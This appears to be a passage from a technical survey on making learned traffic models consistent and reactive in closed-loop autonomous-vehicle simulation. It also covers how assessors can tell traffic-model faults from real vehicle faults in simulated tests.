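For the next tenth of a second, the old plan has a weight of 0.9998 and the noise a weight of 0.02. Four seconds ahead, both weights are 0.71, and at 8 seconds the old plan has no weight. If B has begun to yield, its next moves are therefore nearly fixed, but its motion beyond the crossing can still change. A car that plans to set off in one second also gets a tenth of a second closer to starting at every step, so new plans don't keep postponing the start.

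Jiang and colleagues trained one network to work with both even and rising noise, then ran it in three ways. They scored the rollouts with Waymo's realism score, and repeated two of the tests with a larger model:

| Method | Score | Score, larger model | Network passes per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 8-second forecast, never revised | 0.730 | 0.736 | 16 |
| New forecast every 0.1 s | 0.492 | – | 1,280 |
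| Old forecast refined every 0.1 s | 0.673 | 0.703 | 96 |

Refinement recovers about three quarters of the realism that full re-querying loses. It also needs only one pass per step instead of 16, which matters for diffusion models because each forecast takes so much compute. Making even one new forecast per second took too much compute to run VBD, another diffusion model, on Waymo's full test set, so it was tested that way on only 500 selected scenes. The unrevised forecast scores highest, but its agents can't respond to anything, so it is useless as test traffic.

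The same network produced all three results, so the comparison is good evidence that discarding the plan does harm. Starting from fresh noise can change an agent's mode and also adds a new error to each executed step. Refinement reduces both effects, so the comparison doesn't show which one causes the harm.

SceneDiffuser scored lower than Trajeglish, which generates traffic step by step and reached 0.735 in the same comparison. Jiang and colleagues also departed from Waymo's rules by moving the autonomous vehicle and the traffic in one combined step. A developer would have to check that the method works just as well when outside software drives the vehicle.

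Reaction time needs a separate check. If A suddenly drives on, the network has to override a plan for B that it receives with almost no noise, and this may take several steps.

### Training successive forecasts to agree

Planning software has long used a simpler way to carry a plan over, called trajectory stitching, which joins each new path to the previous one. *Bootstrap Motion Forecasting With Self-Consistent Constraints* points out that stitching is hard to build into a learned model, because training can't compute how the result would change with the network's parameters. Its alternative is a training loss that penalizes disagreement:

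1. Make a forecast from a recorded history.
2. Shift the history forward by a few frames and make a second forecast with the same network.
3. Match the paths in the two forecasts by the distance between their endpoints.
4. Penalize the distance between matched paths over the moments that both forecasts cover.

With $\hat y^{\,k}_{u|t}$ for the position at step $u$ in path $k$ of the forecast made at step $t$, the penalty is

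$$L_{\text{temp}} = \sum_{(k,m)}\;\sum_{u=t+s+1}^{t+T} h\left(\hat y^{\,k}_{u|t}-\hat y^{\,m}_{u|t+s}\right)$$

where $(k,m)$ runs over the matched pairs, $s$ is the shift, and $T$ is the length of a forecast. The function $h$ grows with the square of small differences but only linearly with large ones, so a few bad matches don't dominate training.

The method matches old and new paths in both directions. If each old path were only matched to its nearest new path, two old paths could be matched to the same one, and a new path left unmatched would not be penalized. The method also flips the predicted paths or adds small errors to them before a final correction stage, and penalizes the network if the corrected result changes.

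Adding these constraints made several existing forecasters more accurate on recorded drives. The constraints require extra computation during training but none in the simulator. Closed-loop traffic may benefit less because the penalty applies to the paths but not to their probabilities, so an agent can still reverse its plan when two modes are almost equally likely.

The penalty also assumes that drivers' intentions stay stable over a short shift. If A brakes hard between the two histories, B's forecast should change, but the penalty discourages that change. A forecaster could reduce the penalty to zero by never responding to anything, so the ordinary accuracy loss has to prevent this. Because both histories are recorded, the network also isn't trained to recover from its own errors.

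### Holding an intention fixed

A simulator can also decide once what each driver intends and pass that decision to every later query. If $z$ stands for the intention, the whole rollout has the distribution

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_T\mid x)=\sum_z P(z\mid x)\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(y_t\mid x,y_{<t},z)$$

The simulator draws $z$ at the start of each rollout and keeps it fixed. In the earlier example, where B is equally likely to accelerate or brake, B then goes first in half of the rollouts and yields in the other half, instead of mixing the two in every rollout.

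The intention can be a goal, a command such as "yield", or the latent variables of a CVAE, but it has to remain meaningful as time passes. For example, a latent variable that means "start moving in two seconds" would postpone the start at every query.

MVTE, the enhanced version of MVTA by Wang and colleagues, uses a cruder method, which is to pick one of three trained variants of the model at random and keep it for the whole rollout. This was meant to make the rollouts more varied. The score rose from 0.509 to 0.517 under the original 2023 scoring, though some of the gain may come from the variants' larger networks.

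#### When an intention becomes stubbornness

Agents that keep to a plan may stop reacting to other traffic. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, the goal of each car around the trained vehicle is its recorded position at a random moment in the next 6 seconds. A network then predicts each car's path towards its goal, taking the other vehicles into account. The paper describes the resulting traffic as reactive.

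Yadav and colleagues, whose team included both of that study's researchers, later concluded instead that the goals dominated what the network learned and that the cars closely repeated their recorded motion rather than reacting. Both papers report the same collision rates. With a new forecast every 2 seconds, for example, a vehicle trained among goal-driven cars collided in 2.24% of cases, compared with 2.38% for one trained among replayed cars. The earlier paper presents this as a benefit of reactive traffic, and the later one as a tie. The later reading is safer because repeated training runs differed by about 0.10 percentage points.

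In the crossing example, if the recorded B waited for A, then B's position a few seconds later is just short of the crossing point. A simulated B whose goal is to be there at that time will wait even if A never arrives. The goal fixes the outcome of the encounter, which should depend on what A does in the simulation.

A developer should therefore fix only what a driver would keep whatever the others do, such as the route, the preferred speed or the smallest gap the driver accepts. Which driver goes first must be able to change.

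#### Changing the mode only when the odds change

A simulator can keep a mode such as "goes first" and still revise it in proportion to the news. Suppose the mode's probability was $p$ at the last query and is $q$ now. The agent keeps the mode with probability

$$\min\left(1,\frac{q}{p}\right)$$

and otherwise switches to one of the modes whose probability has risen, chosen in proportion to the rise. If the odds stay at 50/50, B never changes its mind. If "goes first" drops from 51% to 49%, a B that is going first continues to do so with a probability of 96%. If A drives on and the probability drops from 50% to 5%, B gives up its plan nine times out of ten.

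When the probabilities change because of what other road users do, this rule keeps the share of rollouts in each mode exactly as forecast, with as few switches as possible. It needs no retraining, but it requires matching each mode to its counterpart in the next forecast. If a forecaster's probabilities swing for no reason, such as from 70% to 40% and back, some agents will still switch modes with each swing.

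#### Commands from a second model

*Beyond Self-Play* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) divides control of the cars between two models. The first gives each car a command, such as continue or yield, and a waypoint to aim for. It handles the cars one at a time, so that each command can take account of those already given. The second model, a modified version of the forecaster Wayformer, turns the commands into acceleration and steering. The simulator applies these for a tenth of a second and then runs both models again.

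The commands are therefore new at every step, and a car need not keep to the last one. Training could make them steadier. The first model is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good results over a whole drive, so a car that keeps switching between actions and makes no progress loses reward.

Zhang and colleagues tested the system in SUMO, a traffic simulator, on a Californian road network with nine junctions and nearly 300 vehicles at a time:

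| Traffic model | Collisions per 1,000 km | Hard accelerations per km |
|---|---|---|
| Commands and modified Wayformer | 2.4 | 0.169 |
| Wayformer alone | 4.8 | 0.169 |
| MotionLM | 6.2 | 0.168 |
| Learned commands, carried out by fixed rules | 3.3 | 0.312 |

The commands halved Wayformer's collisions but did not make its acceleration smoother. In one illustrated scene, a stopped car sets off with a command but stays still under plain Wayformer. However, the modified Wayformer also trained on examples of recovering from errors, so the commands may not account for the whole drop in collisions. Even the best system has a collision every 420 km, far more often than human drivers do.

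### Training a forecaster on its own driving

None of these methods trains a forecaster to handle the unfamiliar situations its own errors lead to. An early solution, DAgger, lets the model drive and has an expert label the right action in every state it reaches, which takes too much human work for traffic. Other methods shift recorded cars sideways or turn them slightly during training, but this can create motion that no real car could produce.

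Yadav and colleagues use the forecaster's own driving and take the recording as the expert. With forecasts of 6 seconds and a training interval of 2 seconds, they proceed as follows:

1. Make a forecast with several modes from the recorded history, and find the mode closest to the recording.
2. Move the car along this mode for 2 seconds, while all other traffic replays.
3. Make a new forecast from the position and motion that result.
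4. Penalize the distance between the same mode in the new forecast and the rest of the original recording.
5. Do the same once more at 4 seconds.

The loss for the paths is

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\sum_{n=0}^{N}\lambda_n\sum_{t=n\Delta+1}^{T}-\log \mathcal L\left(Y_t\mid \hat Y^{\,m^*}_{n,t}\right)$$

where $n=0$ is the forecast from the recorded history and the $N$ later ones start from the model's own driving. $\Delta$ is the training interval, $m^*$ is the mode chosen in step 1, $\lambda_n$ is a weight, and $\mathcal L$ is the likelihood of the recorded position $Y_t$ under the forecast. Only the first forecast trains the mode probabilities.

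The researchers compared this closed-loop training with ordinary training of the same network on nuScenes. The first column gives the re-query interval in the test:

| Interval | Collisions, ordinary | Collisions, closed-loop | Off-road, ordinary | Off-road, closed-loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s (one forecast) | 2.97% | 2.96% | 1.02% | 0.95% |
| 2 s | 2.49% | 2.38% | 1.13% | 0.86% |
| 0.5 s | 3.95% | 3.08% | 5.65% | 1.86% |

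With a single forecast, the two versions perform about equally, so an open-loop test would show little difference between them. With a new forecast every half second, the ordinary version leaves the road more than five times as often as it does with a single forecast. Closed-loop training removes about two thirds of these departures.

Each mode had its own rollout, so the rise from 1.02% to 5.65% comes from drift, not from random switching between modes. A simulator that redraws the mode at every query would also have random switching, which this training does not prevent.

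In the paper's table, the closed-loop version's advantage over the ordinary version grows with higher re-query rates. However, the closed-loop version still has more collisions and road departures when re-queried every half second than every 2 seconds, so closed-loop training reduces the harm from short intervals but doesn't eliminate it. The table therefore doesn't support the claim in the paper's summary that the closed-loop version itself improves with higher re-query rates.

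On DeepScenario, which contains drone footage of busy intersections, the off-road rate at half a second fell from 22.3% to 8.6%, and the collision rate fell from 4.5% to 2.9%. The gains were smaller when Yadav and colleagues applied the method to a different forecaster, QCNet, on Argoverse 2, where the off-road rate fell from 16.7% to 15.1%. They suggest that Argoverse 2's finer time steps already keep ordinary forecasts from drifting much.

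#### Correcting a mode only for its own errors

Step 4 corrects the same mode throughout instead of choosing the closest mode again at each new forecast. Choosing again could correct the wrong mode. If the car drove along "goes first" for 2 seconds and "yields" was then closest to the recording, training would correct "yields" for a speed that "goes first" produced.

Yadav and colleagues found that choosing again every half second raised the final error of the most likely path from 7.9 m to 12.5 m and the collision rate from 3.1% to 3.5%. Choosing again every 2 seconds lowered the collision rate from 2.4% to 1.9% but made the paths less accurate. Keeping modes separate is the better choice for traffic that has to preserve distinct modes.

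Making a drifted car return to the recorded path did not appear to cause sudden swerves in the tests. Violations of the limit on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, fell from 0.44% to 0.10%, probably because a car that drifts less needs smaller corrections.

#### The stopped gradient

Training computes a gradient, which gives the effect of a small change in each of the network's parameters $\theta$ on the loss. The loss of the second forecast, $L_2$, depends on the parameters in two ways:

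$$\frac{dL_2}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial \theta}+\frac{\partial L_2}{\partial s}\,\frac{\partial s}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $s$ is the car's state after it follows the first forecast. The first term improves the forecast made from that state. The second term changes the first forecast so that the car ends up in a different state.

With the second term, training can make the first forecast end wherever the rest of the path is easiest to predict, instead of teaching the network to recover from where it really ends up. For example, B might learn to arrive at the 2-second mark slightly slow because slow cars are easier to forecast. This shortcut only works if the next query comes after exactly 2 seconds. Yadav and colleagues therefore remove the second term by stopping the gradient, which treats $s$ as fixed data.

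They tested this with training intervals of 1.5, 2 and 3 seconds. With the full gradient, each model had its lowest collision rate at the interval it had trained with. With the stopped gradient, the models also worked well at shorter intervals. The shortcut is their hypothesis, and the experiment doesn't observe it directly, but the match between training interval and best test interval is hard to explain without it.

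Stopping the gradient also reduces computation, as does using a longer training interval. Training at 2-second intervals takes two additional forecasts per example, while training at half-second intervals takes eleven. A developer can therefore train at the longer interval and simulate at a shorter one. In these tests, training at 2-second intervals also worked best for simulation at the short re-query intervals, because it leaves time for errors to build up and enough of the recording to correct them.

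Yadav and colleagues' forecaster drove only one car among replayed traffic, so its training never included neighbours that had drifted from their recorded paths. It meets such neighbours when it drives every car. The recorded path is also the wrong target if the vehicle under test does something new. For example, if vehicle A yielded to B in the recording but drives on in the test, B should not return to its recorded path.

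### Other ways to train in the loop

The earlier goal-oriented study used much the same training method, but replaced about half of the replayed traffic with goal-driven cars. At one Frankfurt intersection, switching from a single forecast to a new one every half second raised the collision rate from 1.4% to 14.0% for the ordinary version and from 1.3% to 5.8% for the closed-loop version. Since the goal-driven cars hardly reacted, most of this benefit probably came from exposure to drift during training.

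MVTA trains on rollouts with the same 0.1-second interval as its simulations and computes a loss at every step. Its developers say their method resembles that of TrafficSim, an earlier simulator trained by passing the gradient through the whole rollout. The shortcut would harm MVTA less than it would harm a model that has to work at several intervals.

CAT-K fine-tunes a model that has already learned to predict drivers' next moves. It generates new rollouts and, at each step, picks whichever of the model's most likely moves ends closest to the recorded position. This keeps the rollouts near the recording, and the model then trains on them. RoaD extends this approach to models whose moves don't come from a fixed list.

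Guiding the rollouts keeps the car close to the recording, so the recording remains a sensible target, but the model gets little practice with large errors. Yadav and colleagues therefore leave their rollouts unguided and accept that the recorded path may sometimes be hard to rejoin.

UniMM also trains on closed-loop samples. According to the goal-oriented study, it is one of the methods that backpropagate through the simulation, and such methods can leak future information into forecasts that should depend only on the past.

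### Simulators that predict only the next move

Next-token simulators such as SMART and Trajeglish choose one small movement at a time, as *MotionLM* does, so they have no long forecast to discard. Their training concentrates on the part of the future that the simulator executes. BehaviorGPT instead predicts a patch of several consecutive time steps, which makes it harder to get a good training score by copying the last movement.

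These models still drift, so they also benefit from closed-loop training, though the reported gains are modest. *Bridging Local Observation and Global Simulation in Closed-Loop Traffic Modeling* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) reports a realism score of 0.763 for SMART and 0.765 for CAT-K, which adds closed-loop training. The collision rate was 5.5% for SMART and 4.7% for CAT-K, and both left the road in 12.5% of cases.

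The same work treats a fault that better imitation can't remove: simulated cars sometimes stop for no reason because recorded drivers braked for things that the sensors missed. The proposed remedy, CRAFT, leaves the simulator unchanged and adds a second network that judges its moves:

1. Run the simulator several times from each recorded starting point.
2. Let a program label each agent's behaviour at each moment as reasonable or not, using rules about collisions, traffic law and physically possible motion.
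3. Train the second network to predict these labels.
4. During simulation, take several likely next moves for each agent, advance the scene by one step for each, and let the network score the results.
5. Raise the probability of moves with high scores, then draw one.

If a move has probability $P(a)$ and score $R(a)$, its new probability is proportional to

$$P(a)\,e^{\beta R(a)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the adjustment. In an invented example, B has a clear road, but the simulator gives "brake" 60% and "continue" 40%. If their scores are 0.2 and 0.9 and $\beta$ is 2, the probabilities become 27% and 73%.

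CRAFT reduced collisions by 31% and traffic violations by 33%, but it requires extra computing in every step of every rollout. The adjustment can also go too far and remove mistakes that real drivers make. Applying the labelling rules directly during simulation, without the second network, lowered realism slightly, from 0.765 to 0.761.

### Traffic that learned by self-play

Self-play uses no forecasts or recordings. Many copies of one driving policy share simulated roads and are trained by reinforcement learning, with rewards for making progress without crashing. The policy outputs only its next action, so its actions can't contradict an earlier forecast. It also trains only in situations that its own driving produced, which removes the usual cause of drift.

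Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a policy called Gigaflow on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. It set new best scores on three planning benchmarks without training on their data. In late 2026, Charraut, Jaeger and colleagues, in *Announcing OpenGigaflow*, released an open version with trained agents. These agents learned on the CARLA simulator's artificial maps and reach similar scores. The original training recipe now needs one graphics processor instead of eight.

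OpenGigaflow is also fast, handling 10.5 million agent steps per second on eight processors, or about a thousand 80-step rollouts with 128 agents each. A diffusion model that needs at least 80 passes for one such rollout is much slower.

The main doubt about self-play traffic is whether it drives like people. According to Zhang and colleagues, self-play settles into strategies that work well against copies of the same policy but may not match human habits. At the crossing, the copies could learn that the car from the west always yields, or that the faster car always goes first. Either convention prevents crashes and earns full reward, even if real drivers there go first equally often from both directions. A vehicle designed for human traffic might then do badly in the test for reasons that don't exist on real roads.

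*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* describes its policy's behaviour as naturalistic. Its benchmark results can't show whether this is true, because the benchmarks mainly reward safe and efficient driving, which a policy can achieve without driving like a human. Zhang and colleagues' experiment is weak evidence that self-play produces unnatural driving. Their self-play baseline accelerated hard almost twice as often as the learned forecasters, but it used fixed rules to carry out its decisions, and those rules may have caused the hard acceleration.

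Self-play agents are therefore a good choice for testing whether a vehicle can cope with competent, responsive traffic. A developer should compare the agents' speeds, gaps and yielding with recorded traffic before using them to estimate how often something happens on real roads.

### The Waymo ranking in 2026

Public listings suggest that next-token models with additional closed-loop training lead Waymo's ranking of simulated traffic. In mid-2026, the benchmark tracker Wizwand listed SMART-R1, a version of SMART refined by reinforcement learning, first under the 2025 scoring rules, with 78.58 points out of 100. But Wizwand's *Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* page also shows a score of 78.65 without naming the model, so SMART-R1 may not hold first place.

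Wizwand lists SMART as the leader under the 2024 rules, with a score of 75.11. Waymo changed the scoring in 2025 by adding a check for running red lights and counting time to collision only for vehicles, so the rise to 78.58 does not measure progress.

The ranking is a good reason to consider a next-token model for a new simulator, but a weaker reason to replace a forecaster that already works, because the score hardly measures consistency or reaction time.

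### Choosing a remedy

A developer with an existing forecaster should start with the changes that need no retraining. Keeping each agent's mode between queries is easy and shows how much of the problem came from redrawing the mode each time. If cars still leave the road or crash more often as the rollout goes on, the developer should next try closed-loop training with a stopped gradient. Refining the old plan suits diffusion models, which can start from a partly noisy forecast, but most other forecasters would need a new input to do this. The developer should repeat the reaction tests after each change, because several of these remedies can make agents slower to respond.

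| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An agent's plan changes even when the input is identical | The simulator draws a new mode at every query | Keep the mode, and change it only as far as the odds change |
| The plan flips when two modes are almost equally likely | Near tie | The same rule, since a loss on the paths alone doesn't steady the probabilities |
| A driver who slowed to yield speeds up again a second or two later | The history no longer contains the decision | Longer history, or carry the plan or intention over |
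| Crashes and road departures increase during the rollout | Drift into unfamiliar states | Closed-loop training |
| The traffic is good at only one re-query interval | Training changed earlier forecasts to suit that interval | Stop the gradient |
| Waiting cars never set off | Each new plan postpones the start | Refine the old plan, add commands, or use a next-token model |
| Cars stop on a clear road | The recordings omit what drivers were braking for | Score the possible next moves and reweight them |
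| Cars hold their course into an obvious conflict | The goal or intention contains the outcome of the encounter | Fix only the route and driving style |
| Cars avoid crashes but yield in unfamiliar ways | Self-play produced its own conventions | Compare with recordings, or use a model that learned from them |

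## Judging whether a simulated test says anything about the vehicle

When a simulated test ends in a crash, the vehicle under test may have driven badly, or the simulated traffic may have done something that no real driver would do. Unrealistic traffic can also hide faults, because cars that give way to everything make a dangerous vehicle look safe. Before using a result to judge the vehicle, an assessor has to rule out that the traffic caused the crash or hid a fault by behaving unrealistically.

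### How bad traffic produces false findings

In an invented example, A is the vehicle under test, and A and B are each 30 m from the crossing point, travelling at 10 m/s. The forecaster controlling B samples "yields", and B brakes at 2 m/s² for one second. A's software reasonably holds its speed in response. Then the forecaster samples "goes first", and B accelerates at 1 m/s². The cars are now two seconds from a collision. If A takes half a second to respond, it has to brake at about 4.3 m/s² to stop short of B's lane.

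The test records either hard braking or a crash in which A drove into the path of an accelerating car. A developer who trusts this result may make A's software wait until B has stopped completely, which is rarely necessary with real drivers. A fault in B's forecaster would then have made the software worse on real roads.

Unexplained stops can mislead in a similar way. Wang and colleagues describe simulated cars that brake for no reason, because recorded drivers braked for things that the recording car's sensors missed. A vehicle under test that is following such a car may run into it. On the real road, the vehicle might also have seen what made the driver ahead brake.

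Even if such errors are rare, they can outnumber the vehicle's real faults. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 encounters, the vehicle causes 10 crashes and errors by the simulated traffic cause another 100. Only 9% of the reported crashes are evidence of faults in the vehicle, and the reported crash rate is 1.1% instead of 0.1%.

The extra crashes also make improvements hard to see. If a new software version halves the real faults, the total falls from 110 to 105, a change that could easily be due to chance. To detect it at two standard errors, the developer would need about 340,000 encounters with each version. If the traffic caused no crashes, 24,000 would be enough.

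### Correlation and reaction

A joint forecaster learns which futures occurred together in the recordings, but a test of new driving software depends on what the other drivers would do if the vehicle acted differently. Rahmani and colleagues call this "counterfactual validity under intervention" and list it among the requirements that earlier surveys of traffic simulation didn't fully address.

At the crossing, suppose that half of the drivers of B are relaxed and slow down early, while the other half are in a hurry and don't. In the recordings, A's human driver watches B and goes first only if B is slowing. Whenever A goes first, B therefore yields. Now new software makes A drive on every time. The relaxed drivers still yield. Of the hurried ones, 80% notice in time and brake, and the rest crash into A. (These figures are invented too.)

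If $h$ stands for the type of driver in B, the two quantities are

$$P(Y^B \mid Y^A) = \sum_h P(Y^B \mid Y^A, h)\,P(h \mid Y^A)$$

$$P(Y^B \mid \mathrm{do}(Y^A)) = \sum_h P(Y^B \mid Y^A, h)\,P(h)$$

where "do" means that A's path is set from outside, whatever B's driver is like. The formulas differ only in the last factor. In the recordings, A going first is evidence that B's driver is relaxed, so B yields with a probability of 100%. When the software always drives on, A's path carries no such evidence, and B yields with a probability of $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.8$, or 90%.

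A simulator can misuse the joint forecast in two ways, with opposite results:

| How B behaves when A always drives on | Crashes |
|---|---|
| Like real drivers | 10% |
| The forecaster receives A's whole future path and predicts B from it | 0% |
| The forecaster draws a scene with an expected path for A, and B carries out its part in full | 50% |

If the forecaster is given A's whole path in advance, B gives way too readily. If it samples the scene beforehand, A yields and B goes first in half of the samples. In those cases, A drives on instead of yielding, and B hits it.

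These recordings contain no case in which A drove on in front of a hurried driver, so better training on them wouldn't produce the right answer. The 80% has to come from other data, such as recordings of less careful drivers in A's place, or from assumptions about how people react.

#### The rule that keeps the vehicle and the traffic apart

The Waymo challenge's separation rule excludes both misuses because the vehicle's software and the traffic model must each compute their next step from the past alone. The traffic model never receives the vehicle's plan, and it can't base the traffic's motion on a plan that the vehicle's software doesn't carry out. Li and colleagues apply the same rule in AETHER, with steps of a quarter of a second instead of a tenth.

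This rule keeps future information out of the traffic model, but the model can still make wrong inferences from the past. Suppose that in many recordings B's driver waved A through, but the data don't include the wave. The model then learns that B usually yields when A presses on. If new software driving A presses on without a wave, the simulated B still yields. The error is small when B's own motion already shows what its driver intends, because A's behaviour then adds little information.

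It is also hard to check that a traffic model follows the rule. In the 2023 challenge, entrants simulated both the traffic and the vehicle and uploaded the finished paths. Montali and colleagues checked each entry by reading the team's report and found the rules tricky to apply. They suggest running the traffic against driving software that the entrant doesn't control. Waymo still has entrants simulate the vehicle themselves, so a high score doesn't show that the traffic works with anyone else's software.

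### Discarding rollouts that contain collisions

Discarding every rollout that contains a crash can hide the vehicle's faults, even though the remaining traffic looks realistic because real crashes are rare. In the invented test with 110 crashes, it removes the 10 that reveal faults in the vehicle along with the 100 that the traffic caused, so the vehicle appears to have a perfect record.

CAD, an entry in the 2023 challenge, discarded futures with collisions and sampled new futures. Montali and colleagues warn that this can remove crashes caused by the autonomous vehicle and give "a misleadingly optimistic view" of its performance. A poor planner should sometimes crash among realistic agents, although they accept that people prefer traffic without collisions. Even with discarding, CAD scored lower on collisions than the Wayformer baseline that re-queried every half second, with a likelihood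 of 0.568 compared with 0.870.

Discarding rollouts that end in a crash also distorts the set that remains. If A always drives on and 10% of encounters end in a crash, B yields in every remaining rollout. The simulated drivers then behave as if they had been given A's future path. A reckless vehicle looks as safe as one that waits for B, and it crosses sooner.

Removing only the crashes between two simulated cars is safer but not always right, because the vehicle may have caused those too. For example, it may cut in front of a simulated car, which then swerves into another. To check, a developer can rerun the scene with a careful reference driver in place of the vehicle and the same random numbers for the traffic. If the simulated cars still crash into each other, the vehicle probably didn't cause the crash. Developers should also report how many rollouts they discarded for each vehicle,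 since a vehicle that causes more crashes will have more rollouts discarded.

### Checks an assessor can run

#### The recorded human path

The assessor replays the human driver's recorded path in place of the vehicle under test and counts the crashes. The human got through the scene safely, so frequent crashes suggest a problem with the simulated traffic.

In Peng and colleagues' tests on randomly chosen nuPlan scenes, the human driver's path scored 75.9 out of 100 among rule-based IDM cars, while PDM-Closed, a planner that itself uses IDM, scored 91.6. Among learned agents, the human path scored 94.3 and PDM-Closed 90.6. When a rule-based planner beats the human driver by about 16 points, the test is probably measuring how well the planner suits the traffic.

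Even with learned traffic, the human path failed outright 8.5% of the time on the harder scenes, for example by colliding severely or leaving the road. The most reliable planner failed 15.8% of the time, but the planner was probably not to blame for all of those failures.

This check can also expose scoring errors. The website for NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026), a competition for driving software, lists a fault that reported violations in some scenes even when the vehicle followed the recorded path. The organizers fixed it before reopening the competition in September.

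A few crashes don't prove that the simulated traffic is bad, because the vehicle replaying a recorded path can't react to it. If B yielded in the recording but goes first in the simulation, A still follows its recorded path, even though A's human driver would have braked. The check is therefore most useful for comparing traffic models and finding individual crashes to examine.

#### Software with known faults

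Traffic that gives way to everything passes the human-path check easily. To detect such traffic, the assessor can test a version of the driving software that has been deliberately made worse, such as one that brakes a second late or ignores cars coming from the west. If this version does as well as the normal one, the test can't find that fault, and a clean result for the normal version means little.

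#### Driving software the traffic model has never met

A traffic model may behave well only when it also drives the vehicle. *AutoWorld* (2026) presents a learned traffic model and tests it with independent planners driving the vehicle. The comparison is with Nexus, a diffusion model for traffic:

| Planner driving the vehicle | Traffic model | Vehicle–agent collision rate | Agent–agent collision rate |
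|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Nexus | 34.5% | 22.0% |
| Rule-based | AutoWorld | 10.5% | 8.9% |
| Learned | Nexus | 38.3% | 27.2% |
| Learned | AutoWorld | 13.1% | 11.3% |

Each planner had about three times as many collisions in Nexus traffic as in AutoWorld traffic. The simulated cars also hit each other far more often in Nexus, which suggests that much of the difference comes from the traffic. AutoWorld's agents performed better, but their score for physically possible motion fell from 94.9 when AutoWorld controlled everything to 89.4 and 88.1 with the outside planners.

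Peng and colleagues also tested Nexus with a different planner and different scenes, and the vehicle collided only 1.75% of the time. The set-ups differ too much to tell what caused the gap, but an assessor can't treat a simulated collision rate as a property of the vehicle alone.

#### A different re-query interval

The re-query interval belongs to the simulator, so changing it shouldn't change which vehicle is better. The assessor runs every vehicle at several intervals and compares the rankings. In this invented example, the figures are crashes per 1,000 encounters:

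| Re-query interval | Cautious software | Assertive software |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 41 | 28 |
| 0.2 s | 19 | 17 |
| 0.5 s | 4 | 11 |

At an interval of 0.1 seconds, the assertive software looks safer, probably because B keeps changing its plan and a vehicle that crosses quickly is exposed to fewer changes. At 0.5 seconds, B is steadier and the ranking reverses. The assessor should then draw no conclusion until other checks show which traffic is closer to real driving. An unchanged ranking would have been only mildly reassuring, because a fault such as B always giving way can affect every interval equally.

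Changing the traffic model is a stronger version of this check. It did not change the ranking in Li and colleagues' tests, but it put PlanTF ahead of PDM-Closed in Peng and colleagues' harder scenes. The ranking also depends on the measure, because PDM-Closed still avoided outright failure slightly more often in those harder scenes (80.9% compared with 79.4%).

The assessor has to repeat each run to know how much of a difference in results is noise. In AETHER, at least 5% of episodes switched between "collision" and "no collision" when Li and colleagues repeated them without changing anything. The AlpaSim organizers give the leading teams extra evaluation runs for the same reason.

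#### Fault for each crash

A simple rule can sort many crashes by fault. Li and colleagues count a collision as the vehicle's fault unless the vehicle is stationary or a faster car hits it from behind. This rule works well for replayed traffic, where most false crashes are rear-end collisions.

The rule works less well at the crossing. Under it, A is at fault if B starts to yield, then changes its plan and drives into A's side, but not if A stops on the crossing point for no reason and B hits it. A better test is to go back to the last moment when A could still have stopped and look at what B was doing. If B was clearly yielding until then, the crash is weak evidence about A.

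The assessor can also rerun the seconds before the crash with a different traffic model. When Li and colleagues replaced AETHER's traffic with a few IDM cars, the collision outcome changed in 52% of episodes for one driving system and 45% for another. But the swap also reduced the number of cars, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the cars' behaviour.

If the driving software relies on simulated camera images, faults in those images can also cause crashes. AETHER therefore marks each moment as trusted or not, depending on how far the vehicle has strayed from the recorded path. With responsive traffic, 64% of the at-fault collisions happened at trusted moments, and Li and colleagues attribute only these to the driving software.

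Even an imperfect fault check helps a great deal. Suppose it clears the vehicle in 90 of the 100 crashes caused by bad traffic, but also in 1 of the 10 caused by real faults. That leaves 19 crashes, 9 of them caused by real faults. The share caused by real faults rises from 9% to 47%, and 19 crashes are few enough for a person to examine one by one.

### How current benchmarks move their traffic

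AlpaSim is NVIDIA's open-source simulator for driving software that works from camera images. It reconstructs recorded scenes and renders what the cameras would show from the vehicle's new position. A separate component moves the other road users, so developers can replace the traffic model without changing the rest.

NVIDIA's introductory example replays all static and moving objects from the original scene. NVIDIA said it would add other traffic models, such as CAT-K.

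A test can be called closed-loop if the vehicle's actions affect what it sees next, even if the other drivers don't react to it. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026), written by an organizer of the AlpaSim competition, explains that each action changes the simulated vehicle's state, and that new images then feed into its next decision. Neither the article nor NVIDIA's competition website specifies whether the other cars react. Entrants lose points for collisions, so they need to find this out before they try to fix one.

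Other benchmarks have different weak points:

| Benchmark | What moves the other cars | Results to treat with caution |
|---|---|---|
| AlpaSim, introductory example | The recording | Rear-end crashes after the vehicle slows down |
| nuPlan with IDM | A car-following rule | Crashes with crossing traffic, and easy merges |
| nuPlan-R | A learned model for the cars that interact most, the recording for the rest | Crashes with the replayed cars |
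| AETHER | Recorded routes and speeds, with rule-based braking | Encounters in which a real driver would swerve or change lanes |
| Waymo's sim agents challenge | The entrant's model, which also drives the vehicle | Any conclusion about other driving software |

Simulated results can be useful even if the crash rate is wrong, provided they rise and fall with real ones. NVIDIA says that adding AlpaSim rollouts to its evaluation reduced the variance of important real-world measures by up to 83%. A standard technique for this, called control variates, uses situations that have both a real result $R$ and a simulated result $S$, plus many more that have only a simulated one:

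$$\hat R = \bar R - c\left(\bar S_{\text{both}} - \bar S_{\text{all}}\right)$$

The bars denote averages, and $c$ depends on how closely the two kinds of result are related. If the simulator produces too many crashes everywhere, the error cancels in the bracket. With plenty of simulated drives, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between $R$ and $S$, so a reduction of 83% requires a correlation of about 0.91. A correlation that high would be good evidence for the simulator in situations like those the vehicle has driven through, but weaker evidence about new software that behaves in ways the real vehicle never has.

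### The ISO standard for virtual test environments

On October 7, 2026, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published ISO/PAS 34506, a document on qualifying virtual test environments for automated driving. According to ISO (2026), it contains criteria and procedures for assessing them in both open-loop and closed-loop configurations.

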